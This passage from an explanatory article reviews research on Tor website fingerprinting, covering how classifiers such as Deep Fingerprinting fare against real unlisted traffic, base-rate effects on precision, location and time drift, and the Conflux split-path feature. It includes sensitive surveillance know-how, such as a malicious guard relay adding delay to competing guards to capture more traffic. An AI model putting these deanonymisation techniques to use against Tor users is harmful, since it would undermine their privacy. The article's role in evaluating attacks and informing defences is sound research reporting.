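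Average accuracy also hid failures on individual sites. In a test on sites of varied popularity, accuracy was around 60%, yet for 262 of the 307 sites the classifier missed more than three quarters of the visits. One site with over 15,000 visits, almost all of which the classifier recognised, had raised the average. The researchers suspect that these visits were the Tor Browser checking for updates. They conclude that an attacker is unlikely to succeed in monitoring more than about 5 to 25 sites.

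Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, dispute this, arguing that training at the exit needlessly handicaps the observer. An exit relay reveals only the domain, so the observer must treat all of a site's pages as one class, even though their traffic can differ greatly. Some of Cherubin and colleagues' classes also had as few as ten training examples. An observer who visits the pages instead can label each one exactly and collect as many examples as needed.

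To test this, they ran a guard relay and recorded real users' traffic as the unlisted class, without storing addresses or trying to identify destinations. For the listed class, they used automated visits to 103 pages, made from Australia for training and from Canada for testing. The best classifier was Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network that uses only the direction of each packet. It correctly identified 92.2% of listed visits.

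Its precision again depends on the base rate. The first two figures below are from the paper. They imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.34%, which gives the other two if the cutoff stays the same.

| Unlisted visits for each listed one | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% |
| 10 | 95.6% |
| 100 | about 73% |
| 1,000 | about 21% |

The observer could improve the last two figures by setting a stricter cutoff, but would then miss more listed visits. Training on more unlisted traffic also helps. With the cutoff set to catch 90% of listed visits, increasing the unlisted training examples from 2,000 to 20,000 cut false alarms from about 0.8% to 0.2%. At 100 unlisted visits for each listed one, this raised precision from 53% to 80%.

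These examples serve the same purpose as the null samples used to train a none-of-the-above class for images. But the observer has an advantage over the designer of an image classifier, because anyone who runs a guard can record real traffic, while the designer has to guess what unseen inputs will look like.

These results show that real unlisted traffic needn't defeat the attack when listed pages make up a reasonable share of visits. But all the listed visits in the test were automated, so the results don't show how well the attack recognises a real person's visit to a listed page. Shadbeh and colleagues reply that Tor Browser makes its users look alike and deletes cookies when it closes, so a person and a program should produce similar traffic when they load the same page. They acknowledge that their tests leave out behaviour such as interrupting a page load or opening several pages at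 once.

Cherubin and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. On their most favourable set of five sites, a classifier trained on real visits had an average precision of 0.52 across cutoffs, compared with 0.03 for one trained on automated visits. But their classes were whole domains, which may explain much of the gap. Shadbeh and colleagues can't tell which difference in method mattered most, because the data behind the earlier study is unavailable for privacy reasons. They suggest testing on real, accurately labelled visits.

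### When the list is right but the traffic has changed

An observer with a complete list of pages can still fail. In one test by Juarez and colleagues, the user visited only the 100 listed pages, so the closed-world assumption held. A classifier trained on traffic recorded in Leuven was 67% accurate there but only 9% accurate in New York, because the New York traffic violated the second assumption, that test inputs come from the training distribution.

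Newer classifiers can fail in the same way. Robust Fingerprinting, which relies on timing, had an F1 score of 0.964 out of 1 on a standard laboratory dataset. F1 combines precision with the share of listed visits caught. In Shadbeh and colleagues' tests, the score fell to 0.046 when training visits came from Australia and test visits from Canada, but was 0.974 when both countries supplied training and test visits. Both tests included unlisted traffic, so it can't account for the drop.

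Pages also change over time. In the 2014 experiments, accuracy fell below 50% in less than ten days. Robust Fingerprinting degraded more slowly, with an F1 of 0.907 after two months and 0.754 after six.

Tor has also added a feature called Conflux, which splits a visit between two paths with different guards to reduce congestion. An observer who runs one of the guards sees only part of the traffic. Deep Fingerprinting's F1 fell from 0.939 before Conflux to 0.379 with it. An internet provider still sees both paths, so Conflux gives no such protection against it.

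A guard can regain much of what it lost if it is faster than the other guard, because Conflux sends more traffic over the path with less delay. Shadbeh and colleagues simulated this by adding 128 milliseconds of delay to competing guards. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the share of visits to listed sites that Robust Fingerprinting detected rose from 52.2% to 88.1%.

### When a closed-world test makes sense

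*How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) deliberately uses a closed world to study onion services, which are sites reachable only through Tor, partly because there are few enough for an observer to record them all. This approach works if the observer can tell that a user is visiting an onion service and not an ordinary website.

Its other reason is that defenders want to know the best an observer could do. A closed-world test suits this purpose because adding unlisted pages can only give the same classifier more chances to err. If an observer can't tell the listed pages apart when there are no others, that classifier poses little threat to the user in an open world.

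A good result is less reassuring for a company testing its own intrusion detector. If the detector misses attacks on the company's list, the company already has a problem, but catching them all does not establish any limit on what an intruder could do with a new attack.
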